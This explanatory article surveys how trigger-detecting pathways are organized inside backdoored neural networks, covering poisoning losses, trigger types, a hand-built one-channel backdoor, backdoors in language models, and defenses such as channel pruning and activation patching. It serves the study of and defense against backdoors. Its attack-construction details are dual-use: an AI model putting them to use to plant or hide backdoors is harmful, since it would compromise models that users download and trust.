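# How trigger-detecting pathways are organized inside backdoored neural networks

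## What a backdoored network is and how researchers look inside it

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has put in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers call such a network backdoored, or trojaned. The risk arises because training is expensive, so many users download a trained network or pay someone else to train one, then test it on their own data.

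Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that testing a network on ordinary images can fail to reveal a backdoor. They built backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They made 90 versions, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. On ordinary images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, the classifier failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time.

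The definition of a backdoor has two matching requirements. A backdoored network $f$ satisfies, as Nguyen and Tran put it in *WaNet* (2021),

$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(B(x))=c(y)$$

for every clean input $x$ with correct label $y$. Here $B$ is the function that inserts the trigger, and $c$ picks the attacker's label. The simplest choice is a single label $t$, the target class, whatever the true label was. Real networks meet both equations only most of the time, so researchers report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network gets right. Neither means much alone: a broken network that answers $t$ to everything has a perfect attack success rate.

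An attacker can aim at both rates at once by training the network to minimize a loss, or measure of error, with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(B(x)),\,t)\big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the error on one example and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over examples. The clean term preserves ordinary behaviour, the triggered term enforces the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for language models. An attacker who can only insert altered examples into someone else's training data doesn't choose $\lambda$ directly, because the share of triggered examples determines it. If a share $\rho$ of the examples carries the trigger,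 the ordinary average loss equals $(1-\rho)$ times the clean term plus $\rho$ times the triggered term, so $\lambda=\rho/(1-\rho)$. At a share of 10%, the triggered term has a ninth of the clean term's weight.

These attacks are "dirty-label" if the attacker also changes the labels of the altered examples. In a "clean-label" attack, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) explains, the labels stay correct, so the network has to learn the association without any mismatch between image and label. Some attackers skip training and edit the weights directly.

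The loss rewards two outcomes but doesn't specify how the network should produce them. Gu and colleagues drew the most obvious design, in which one network classifies the input, a separate one looks for the trigger, and a final layer uses the second network's output whenever it detects the trigger. But the user normally fixes the architecture, so an attacker can't add components, and any trigger detector has to arise from the weights of the existing ones. The question is whether training produces a distinct detector and switch, much like those in the drawing, or distributes their functions across the whole network.

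Training can produce a detector that responds to something other than the intended trigger. Nguyen and Tran used a slight bending of the image as their trigger. They found that networks trained with only the two loss terms detected small pixel-level artifacts of the bending instead of the bend itself. To prevent this, they added training images that were bent in other ways and correctly labelled.

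### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in where they sit and in whether they look the same in every input. The patches of Gu and colleagues are small and fixed. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended trigger, a faint picture laid over the whole image. Later triggers were meant to be hard for people to see. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduced the number of colours in an image, and *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to generate different noise for each image. When Wang and colleagues asked people to tell triggered images from clean ones, they were wrong 5% of the time for patches, 31% for WaNet's bending and 49% for reduced colour, which is close to guessing. For text, *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion* (2023) describes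 attacks that insert rare words such as "cf" and "bb" into a sentence.

| Trigger | Usual name | What changes in the input | Extent | Same change in every input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadNets | A small pattern covers a few pixels | Local | Yes |
| Blended image | Blended | A faint second picture overlies the first | Whole image | Nearly: the same picture each time |
| Warping | WaNet | Pixels shift slightly along a smooth, fixed field | Whole image | No: same field, different pixel changes |
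| Colour quantization | BPP | Fewer colour levels, with dithering to hide the steps | Whole image | No |
| Sample-specific noise | SSBA | Faint noise that encodes a hidden string | Whole image | No |
| Inserted words | (various) | A rare word or phrase appears in the text | Local | Yes |

Much of the evidence on image backdoors comes from networks shared between studies. *BackdoorBench* (2024) is a public benchmark that includes ready-made backdoored models. For example, most of the models in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) come from it. Sharing models makes results easier to compare, but quirks in how the benchmark's makers trained them can appear in more than one study.

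### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, called activations, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, compute their weighted sums with filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image and applies the same sum at every position. The resulting map of responses is called a channel. One channel might have high values wherever there is a vertical edge, and another wherever there is a patch of yellow. Later layers combine channels to detect larger shapes.

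The usual non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron "active" when its output is above zero and "dormant" when it equals zero. In many networks a step called batch normalization comes just before the ReLU. It rescales each channel's value $z$ to

$$g\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

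where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation as measured during training, and $g$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The shift $b$ matters for backdoors because it can act as a threshold. With $g=1$ and $b=-3$, the ReLU after it outputs zero until the channel's input rises three standard deviations above its usual level.

Transformers, which now dominate language and are common in vision, have a different layout. They cut the input into tokens (pieces of words, or square tiles of an image) and keep one running vector for each position. This vector is the residual stream. Layers do not replace it; each one adds something to it:

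$$h \leftarrow h+\text{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h+\text{MLP}(h)$$

The attention part has several heads, each of which takes a weighted mixture of information from some positions and writes it into another. The MLP part, a small ordinary network, processes each position separately. Because every layer adds its output to the same vector at each position, a signal written at an early layer can remain there until a much later layer uses it.

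Vision transformers and many text classifiers make their final classification from an extra position, the [CLS] token, which corresponds to no word or tile and collects information from the rest of the input. A language model that generates text predicts the next token from the last position, the only one with access to the whole text so far.

### The tools

The most direct method is to compare activations with and without the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this for a traffic-sign classifier, with a sticker as the trigger, and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present. Mahmoud and colleagues instead ran the same triggered prompt through a backdoored language model and its clean original, so any difference came from the altered weights.

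A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. For example, a researcher might record a middle layer's activations for 500 clean and 500 triggered images, then fit a linear classifier to them. If the classifier separates new clean images from triggered ones with 98% accuracy, the layer contains information about the trigger, but this result doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

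Probes can also miss a signal that the model uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Probes trained on ordinary sentences to tell French from English labelled the triggered state English through most of the middle and later layers, yet disrupting that state at any layer stopped the switch. The probes had learned how the model normally represents French, and the trigger's signal took a different form.

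In ablation, a researcher disables a unit by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and then measures the attack success rate and clean accuracy again. If silencing one channel cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 4% but clean accuracy only from 94% to 93.5%, that channel is a backdoor unit. If both rates collapse, the channel contributes to the network's general processing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. It does have a meaning after a ReLU, where an inactive unit outputs zero.

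Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in an activation from another run of the same network. It takes three runs. In the triggered run, the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, noise or other words replace the trigger, and the backdoor stays off. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single part receives its saved activation from the triggered run. With $m$ as a measure of the attacker's output, such as the French logits minus the English ones, the part's contribution is

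$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{triggered}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}\times 100\%$$

If $m$ is 5 with the trigger, −1 without it and 2 after the patch, the part has restored half of the effect. (Patching papers often call the run that shows the behaviour the "clean" run, which for a backdoor is, confusingly, the one with the trigger.)

The percentage recovered depends on how the researcher replaces the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues compared replacing it with random noise and with common English words. At layer 3, patching the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words, because the noise damaged the surrounding text so badly that later heads could not function. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, so figures for early layers warrant the most caution.

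The remaining tools treat the trigger's signal as a direction in the space of activations. Karayalçin and colleagues take $n$ images, make a triggered version of each, and average the differences at layer $l$:

$$r^{l}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{i,\text{trig}}^{l}-x_{i}^{l}\right)$$

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and two clean images give (1, 0) and (3, 1) while their triggered versions give (1, 4) and (3, 5). The backdoor direction is the difference, (0, 4). Steering means adding this vector to a clean image's activations to test whether the network then outputs the target class, or subtracting it from a triggered image's activations to test whether the network outputs the correct class again.

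A more lasting intervention removes the direction from the weights. It replaces each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream with $W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. The new matrices can't write anything along $\hat r$, so in the example, the second number would be zero in everything they write. All of this requires knowing the trigger beforehand, so as it stands, it can be used to study backdoors but not to defend against them.

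### Responding, being needed and being enough

These tools support different claims about a part of the network, and the claims are easily confused. Comparisons and probes test only whether the part responds to the trigger. Ablating the part, or patching a corrupted activation into it during a triggered run, tests whether the attack fails without it. Patching its activation from a triggered run into a clean run, or steering the network on clean inputs, tests whether switching the part on is enough to produce the attacker's output without the trigger.

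A hypothetical classifier of animal photographs shows how much the claims can differ. Its trigger is a white square and its target class is "frog". On a clean photograph of a dog, the "dog" logit is 6 points higher than the "frog" logit. Two channels, A and B, both output 0 on clean photographs and 5 on triggered ones. When active, channel A adds 10 points to the "frog" logit, while channel B adds the same amount to every class.

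A and B have indistinguishable activations, and a probe on either would find the trigger every time. But removing B has no effect, because A still puts "frog" 4 points ahead. Forcing B on when the network is given a clean photograph has no effect either, because "dog" keeps its lead of 6 points. B therefore plays no part in the backdoor, even though it responds perfectly to the trigger. A passes all three tests.

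A channel can also be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If a second channel adds 10 points just as A does, either one is enough, so neither is necessary. If A's 10 points are instead split evenly between two channels, both are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logical gates to make the same point. They explain that a researcher who patches one part at a time, in only one direction, will miss the members of an "or" arrangement or of an "and" arrangement, depending on the direction.

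Actual backdoors show the same split. Mahmoud and colleagues studied features, which are directions that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. In one 8-billion-parameter model, suppressing a certain feature cut the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 89%, but amplifying it on clean prompts produced the behaviour only 2% of the time. For a backdoor that falsifies sentiment ratings, suppressing another feature had no effect, but amplifying it produced the behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. In a different language model, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that features which detect a trigger often do not control the output.

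Published descriptions do not always distinguish between these claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, checked 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

They are also stricter than most about what the causal tests prove. An ablation that lowers the attack success rate shows an average effect over the inputs tested, but it doesn't show that the ablated part was needed for any particular input. Steering shows that moving activations along a direction changes the output, but that direction may combine several features or push the network along a path that the real trigger never takes.

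Ablation can make a part of a network look less or more important than it is. It can understate a part's importance because, in some language models, when a researcher disables one attention head, others partly take over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the other heads made up for about 70% of the loss. Ablation can also overstate the importance of a part that everything passes through. Kulumba and colleagues could stop their trigger completely by corrupting the last position, but that position also carries the model's ordinary predictions, and the output sometimes turned to nonsense. An attack success rate of zero is therefore evidence about the backdoor only if clean accuracy has survived.

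## How few units carry a backdoor in convolutional image classifiers

Researchers often report that only a few channels carry the backdoor in a convolutional image classifier. This can mean that few channels respond to the trigger, that removing a few channels stops the attack, or that a backdoor designed to be as small as possible would need only a few. These three counts can differ widely. For example, in a layer of 512 channels, a trigger might change the activity of 60, removing 5 of those might stop the attack, and a backdoor designed to be as small as possible might need only 1.

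### Detectors in the first layer and the last

The earliest evidence, from Gu and colleagues, concerns which units respond to the trigger. They displayed the 16 first-layer filters of their handwritten-digit classifier, each a 5 by 5 block of weights. Some filters seemed to serve only to recognize the trigger, both in a network backdoored with a single bright pixel and in one backdoored with a small pattern of pixels. They judged this by looking at the weights, which doesn't show whether the attack depended on those filters. The trigger was also unusually easy to detect, because the corner that held it was dark in every clean image.

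Gu and colleagues looked for similar filters in their traffic-sign classifier and found none. Road signs appear at many sizes and angles, and so do the stickers on them. The researchers suggested that this network builds its trigger detector over several layers, much as it combines edges and patches of colour into larger shapes. In the last convolutional layer, the sticker affected only the three groups of neurons already mentioned.

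They also tested whether these groups influence the output. A user who downloads a network often keeps its convolutional layers and retrains only the final layers for a new task, in this case classifying Swedish road signs. Before that retraining, the researchers multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a factor $k$. With $k=1$, the retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. With $k=20$ the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%, and with $k=100$ they were 59.4% and 30.8%. The groups therefore contribute to the errors. But scaling the input weights of neurons that are inactive on clean signs wouldn't change how those signs are classified, so the loss of 15.5 points on clean signs suggests that some of these neurons were slightly active without the trigger. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack would fail without these groups.

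### Removing the quietest channels first

Liu and colleagues ran the removal test in 2018. They reasoned that if the backdoor's neurons are dormant on clean inputs, a defender can find them without knowing the trigger. The defender records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then removes the channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal.

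They tried this on three backdoored networks and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

| Task | Trigger | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing faces | A particular pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Recognizing spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Recognizing traffic signs | A sticky note | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign figures are not comparable with the others because that attack had no target class. Any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success, including mistakes unrelated to the backdoor.

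Pruning went through three phases. The defender first removed channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, with no effect on clean accuracy or attack success. Next came channels that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally, the defender removed channels that clean inputs used, and clean accuracy fell too. Attack success fell sharply after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels, depending on the network.

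That range gives the backdoor's position in the order of removal, which starts with the quietest channel, and not the number of channels that carry the backdoor. In a layer of 256 channels, for example, 68% is 174. If 169 channels are unused and 5 carry the backdoor, the attack collapses at the 174th removal. It also collapses there if 100 channels are unused and 74 carry the backdoor, any one of which is enough to trigger it.

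The abruptness of the fall doesn't show that the backdoor is small, either. A large backdoor with many interchangeable channels would also collapse suddenly, because the attack would keep working until the last of them was gone. The experiment does show that, in these networks, the attack needed channels that were nearly or completely inactive on clean inputs.

Fine-tuning, which means training a network a little further on clean data, tests how silent the backdoor neurons were on clean inputs. Training changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates the neuron, so fine-tuning should leave a silent backdoor intact. Attack success fell only from 99% to 92% for traffic signs, but it fell from 77% to 44% for speech, and fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely for faces. In the speech and face networks, either the backdoor neurons were somewhat active on clean inputs or changes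 elsewhere in the network outweighed their effect.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can use neurons that are active on clean inputs. They produced networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same small group of neurons, between 3% and 15% of the last convolutional layer for the traffic-sign and speech tasks. A neuron's output after a ReLU can be any positive number, so how strongly a neuron is active can signal the trigger even if that neuron is also active on ordinary inputs. When they pruned the face network of this type, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

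### Looking for sensitive channels

Inactivity on clean inputs is only one possible sign of a backdoor channel. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looks for highly sensitive channels instead. A small trigger patch has to produce a large change inside the network, so some channels must react strongly to it.

They first defined a direct measure of this reaction, the trigger-activated change. For channel $k$ in layer $l$ it is

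$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x_i)-F_k^{(l)}(B(x_i))\big\|_2$$

where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's map of responses to image $x$, and $B(x)$ is the same image with the trigger. The measure averages the size of the change, so increases on some images and decreases on others don't cancel out, as they can in the backdoor direction. The researchers computed it for ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network. They had trained it with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest.

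A defender can't compute this measure without the trigger, so they looked for a substitute that depends only on the weights. They chose the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. Formally, it is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A channel with $L=10$ can change by up to ten times as much as the image does, while a channel with $L=0.5$ always changes by at most half as much.

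The exact constant is impractical to compute for a deep network, but an upper limit is easy. A signal passes through one layer after another, and each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most some factor. The product of these factors limits the total:

$$L_k^{(l)}\le \big\|\tilde w_k^{(l)}\big\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\big\|\tilde W^{(i)}\big\|$$

Here $\tilde W^{(i)}$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $\tilde w_k^{(l)}$ is the part of layer $l$'s weights that produces channel $k$, and the bars around a set of weights denote the largest factor by which those weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so it adds no factor.

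The tildes mark weights that include batch normalization. In a trained network, that step multiplies channel $k$ by $g_k/\sigma_k$ and adds a constant, so it merges with the convolution before it:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{g_k}{\sigma_k}\,w_k$$

If a channel's value varied little during training, its $\sigma_k$ is small, so the same convolution weights give it a higher limit. The learned shift $b_k$ does not affect the limit, because it moves the channel's value equally for both inputs. The limit therefore measures how steeply a channel can respond, but not the level at which the ReLU starts to let the signal through.

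The pruning rule has four steps:

1. Merge each convolution with the batch normalization that follows it.
2. For each channel, arrange the merged weights as a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter, and compute the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This approximates the exact factor for the convolution. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so a comparison within the layer can leave it out.
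3. Compute the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these values across the layer.
4. Remove every channel whose value exceeds $m+u\,s$, where $u$ is a number that the defender picks.

Suppose 63 of a layer's 64 channels have the value 1 and the last has the value 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.25, so with $u=3$ the cut-off is 1.78 and the rule removes only the last channel.

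Zheng and colleagues applied the rule to ResNet-18 networks with $u=3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The rule worked against warping and sample-specific noise as well as fixed patches. It was least effective against an attack in which a separate network creates a new trigger for each image, which still succeeded 9.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

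They didn't report how many channels they removed, but the rule sets a maximum. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean. That is a tenth of the channels in a layer for $u=3$ and less than 4% for $u=5$. In ResNet-18's widest layers, which have 512 channels, the rule can remove at most 51 and 19 channels respectively. Removing a small minority of each layer was therefore enough to disable most of these backdoors. A tenth of the channels in the whole network is still several hundred, so "few" describes the proportion better than the count.

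The rule works only on backdoors that are concentrated in a few channels. If a backdoor used a third of a layer's channels equally, those channels would raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and none would stand out enough for the rule to remove it.

The evidence linking a channel's sensitivity to the trigger is weaker than the pruning results. The researchers plotted trigger-activated change against the Lipschitz limit for only one network and one attack, and called the relationship strong without giving a correlation coefficient. The limit also covers every possible change to an image, so a channel that reacts sharply to some ordinary feature could also have a high value. In the pruning experiments, attack success collapsed well before clean accuracy did as the researchers lowered $u$ and removed more channels, although the margin was narrow for a clean-label attack. The best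 $u$ depended on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, an older network without skip connections, but that value failed on the other networks they tried.

### Different prunings and a connected path

Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, repeated the test and looked more closely at which channels the methods remove. When they applied Lipschitz pruning to ResNet-18 networks with six backdoors, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.6% to 2.7%, close to the original result.

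To judge each channel, they removed it alone and measured two changes in the network's loss:

$$\text{BLC}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}}^{\text{without channel}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}},\qquad \text{CLC}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{without channel}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

A positive backdoor loss change (BLC) means the channel helps the backdoor, and a positive clean loss change (CLC) means it helps ordinary classification.

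They then compared four pruning methods on the last convolutional layer of one backdoored network:

- Removing quiet channels, as in 2018, eliminated 88 channels, none of which was a likely backdoor channel.
- Lipschitz pruning removed 33, including some that helped only ordinary classification.
- Reconstructive neuron pruning, which finds channels by making the network unlearn and then recover its ordinary task, also removed 33, but missed the ones with the largest backdoor loss change.
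- Their own method, which searches for a good set of channels by trial and error, removed 136.

The result for quiet channels fits the three phases described by Liu and colleagues. If this layer has the usual 512 channels, 88 is 17% of them, far short of the 68% to 82% at which the earlier attacks collapsed. But removing more channels would have further reduced clean accuracy, which had already fallen by 11 points in the new tests with a patch trigger, where the attack still succeeded 25% of the time.

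The other three methods all brought the patch attack's success rate below 2% in the main tests, but they removed very different numbers of channels, so the number removed depends partly on the method. Reconstructive pruning also worked without removing the channels that had the largest individual effects on the backdoor in that layer. Several channels may have to act together, so that disabling some of the weaker ones is enough, or the method's removals in other layers may have disabled the backdoor. Testing one channel at a time can't distinguish these explanations, and Li, Yu and Yi warn that the effect of removing several channels isn't simply the sum of their individual effects.

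The same study also measured how strongly channels in successive layers are connected, using the total size of the weights through which one channel feeds the other. Backdoor channels in one layer were strongly connected to backdoor channels in the next, but hardly connected to the next layer's clean channels. This suggests that the trained backdoor forms a path through the network, with each layer strengthening the signal for the next. The evidence is an illustration without statistics, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

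Part of that continuity may come from ResNet-18's skip connections, which add a block's input to its output channel by channel, so a signal in channel 40 of one block passes directly to channel 40 of the next. The trigger activated almost the same channel numbers in the last two blocks.

A path of this kind can share filters with ordinary classification. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) used the same two loss changes to sort the filters of networks with six different backdoors. Some filters helped only the backdoor, some only ordinary classification, and some neither. A fourth group, called hybrid filters, helped both, so removing one weakens the attack but also lowers clean accuracy. They suspect that a hybrid filter contains separate weights for each task, but this is an assumption of their method.

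Their work also suggests why Lipschitz pruning succeeds and where it could fail. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, so filters that contribute little tend to shrink, but a filter that serves the backdoor has to keep extra weights for it. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that mattered equally for clean accuracy. However, they found that some more advanced attacks leave backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing. A rule that removes only filters with unusually large values would miss these.

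### Facial expressions as triggers

Triggers that resemble ordinary features are a harder test of the idea that few units carry a backdoor. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) built backdoors into eight face-recognition networks. For four, the trigger was a photo-app filter that made the person look older or younger, or added makeup or a smile. These filters altered 78% to 88% of the image. For the other four, the trigger was a real facial expression, such as raised eyebrows or a natural smile.

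In all eight networks, triggered images produced high activations in several neurons of the layer before the output. The researchers took this as evidence that more than one neuron encodes the trigger, which matters because the detection method ABS looked for a single compromised neuron. But they reported no test of removing those neurons, and didn't compare the high activations with the same neurons' activity on clean images. Since smiles are an ordinary part of faces, some of the high activations may come from neurons that would respond to a smile even in a network without a backdoor.

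The attacks with real expressions were also weaker, succeeding between 60% and 90% of the time when half of the training images contained the trigger. They were tested less thoroughly too, on only ten triggered images for each expression. *FaceHack* therefore shows that a trigger can activate several neurons, but not that a backdoor needs several.

### A backdoor one channel wide

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor to show how small one could be. In a trained network, they replaced a narrow chain of channels, often only one per layer, with a chain that responded to the trigger and acted only on the target class. In VGG-16, this chain took up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity.

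The median attack success rate was above 99% for every architecture tested, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The drop in clean accuracy varied far more.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 (median, points) | Clean accuracy lost on ImageNet (median, points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | Not tested |
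| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 3.45 | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.37 | 13.56 |

Most of this variation reflects how much each network depended on the channels it lost. Losing one channel per layer barely affects a wide network, but it may remove something important from a narrow one. Among ten ResNet-110 networks, clean accuracy fell by about one and a half points in the best case and from 93% to 28% in the worst. False alarms, in which the new chain responds to a clean image, can lower clean accuracy further.

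Some triggers were too complicated for such a narrow chain. Qi and colleagues used two channels per layer to recognize printed triggers photographed at different angles and distances. An Instagram-style photo filter needed three, and even then the chain couldn't separate triggered from clean images well. At its most sensitive setting, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, but clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 73% to 63%. At a stricter setting that kept clean accuracy near 70%, the attack succeeded only 38% of the time.

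A faint picture blended over the whole image worked 99% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, so the size of the trigger was not the obstacle. That picture is the same in every image, whereas a filter's effect depends on the photograph beneath it. If this difference also matters in trained backdoors, the facial filters in *FaceHack* probably involve more neurons than a patch does.

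These results prove that a one-channel backdoor fits inside standard architectures, but not that training on triggered examples would produce one. Qi and colleagues also compared trained and built-in backdoors directly, using VGG-16 networks with the same trigger. They removed 95% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, and then fine-tuned on clean data. The trained backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The built-in chain's success rate rose from 98% to 99%, even though clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

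The chain survived this kind of pruning because its channel in the last convolutional layer could also be active on clean images. The chain was designed to become inactive on those images only in the last fully connected layer before the output, a layer the pruning didn't cover.

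## How a backdoor stays silent on clean inputs

A channel that detects the trigger must also have little effect on the output when the trigger is absent, or clean accuracy would fall. The gate is whatever keeps that effect near zero.

A backdoor may stay silent on clean inputs because the network gates it precisely, or because those inputs contain nothing resembling the trigger. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing near misses, such as the right patch in the wrong corner or half of a trigger phrase. For example, a crude detector that responded to any brightness in the trigger's corner would have stayed silent on Gu and colleagues' clean digits, where that corner was always dark, but it would respond constantly to ordinary photographs.

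### Threshold, conjunction and cancellation

The simplest gate is a threshold. Clean inputs give the detecting unit some evidence for the trigger, but never enough to activate it. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, constructed a small example by hand. Two neurons classify the input from $d$ informative features, and a third reads only the feature $x_1$, where the trigger appears. On clean inputs $x_1$ is random noise, and the trigger sets it to a fixed value $\psi$. The third neuron outputs

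$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1-b}{d}\right)$$

so noise below the threshold $b$ has no effect. With the trigger, the output is $(\psi-b)/d$, which has to outweigh ordinary evidence of average size $\eta$. The weight that connects this neuron to the final decision must therefore exceed $\eta d/(\psi-b)$. If $\psi$ is 6, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 triples the weight required, because less of the signal gets through.

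A conjunction requires every part of the trigger. Suppose a trigger has three parts, and part $i$ adds $p_i = 1$ to a unit's input when present and 0 when absent. The unit $\text{ReLU}(p_1+p_2+p_3-2.5)$ outputs 0.5 when all three parts are present and 0 if any is missing. This is still a threshold, but it works as a conjunction only because no part can contribute more than 1. If a single part could contribute 3, that part alone would activate the unit.

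In cancellation, the backdoor's units are active on clean inputs, but other units undo their effect. One unit might add 8 to the target class's logit on every input while another subtracts 8, and the trigger switches off the subtraction. Removing the subtracting unit would make the network predict the target class on clean images, whereas removing a detector whose output must pass a threshold could only weaken the attack.

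### The cost of a threshold

Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z+t-b)$, where $b$ is the threshold. The input's ordinary content contributes $z$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trigger contributes $t$, which is 6 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

| Threshold $b$ | Clean inputs that activate the unit | Triggered inputs that activate it |
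|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 97.7% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. In 10,000 clean images, the lower threshold gives about 13 false alarms and the higher one usually gives none. In 10,000 triggered images, the lower threshold misses about 13 triggers and the higher one misses about 228.

Training sets the exchange rate through the share $\rho$ of triggered examples. If every activation produces the target class and all errors count equally, the threshold with the fewest errors is

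$$b=\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

This gives a best threshold of 3.37 when 10% of the training examples carry the trigger and 3.77 when 1% do. The threshold rises as the trigger becomes rarer in training because false alarms then matter more relative to misses.

To reduce both errors together, the network has to separate clean and triggered inputs more widely. A second detector can do this if its noise is independent of the first's. The trigger then adds 12 to the sum of the two outputs, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 1.41. With a threshold of 6, false alarms and misses both fall to about 0.001%. This is one possible reason for a trained backdoor to use several channels instead of one.

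Real backdoor channels resemble this unit in at least some networks. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined channel values just before the ReLU in a backdoored ResNet-18 in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. In a typical backdoor channel, the values for clean and triggered images formed two separate, roughly normal distributions, while in other channels the two distributions coincided.

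They took the highest value anywhere in the channel's map. This matters because a convolutional channel applies the same threshold at every position, so the threshold has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare across the whole image. If each of 1,024 positions had an independent 0.003% chance of a false alarm, about 3% of clean images would activate the channel somewhere.

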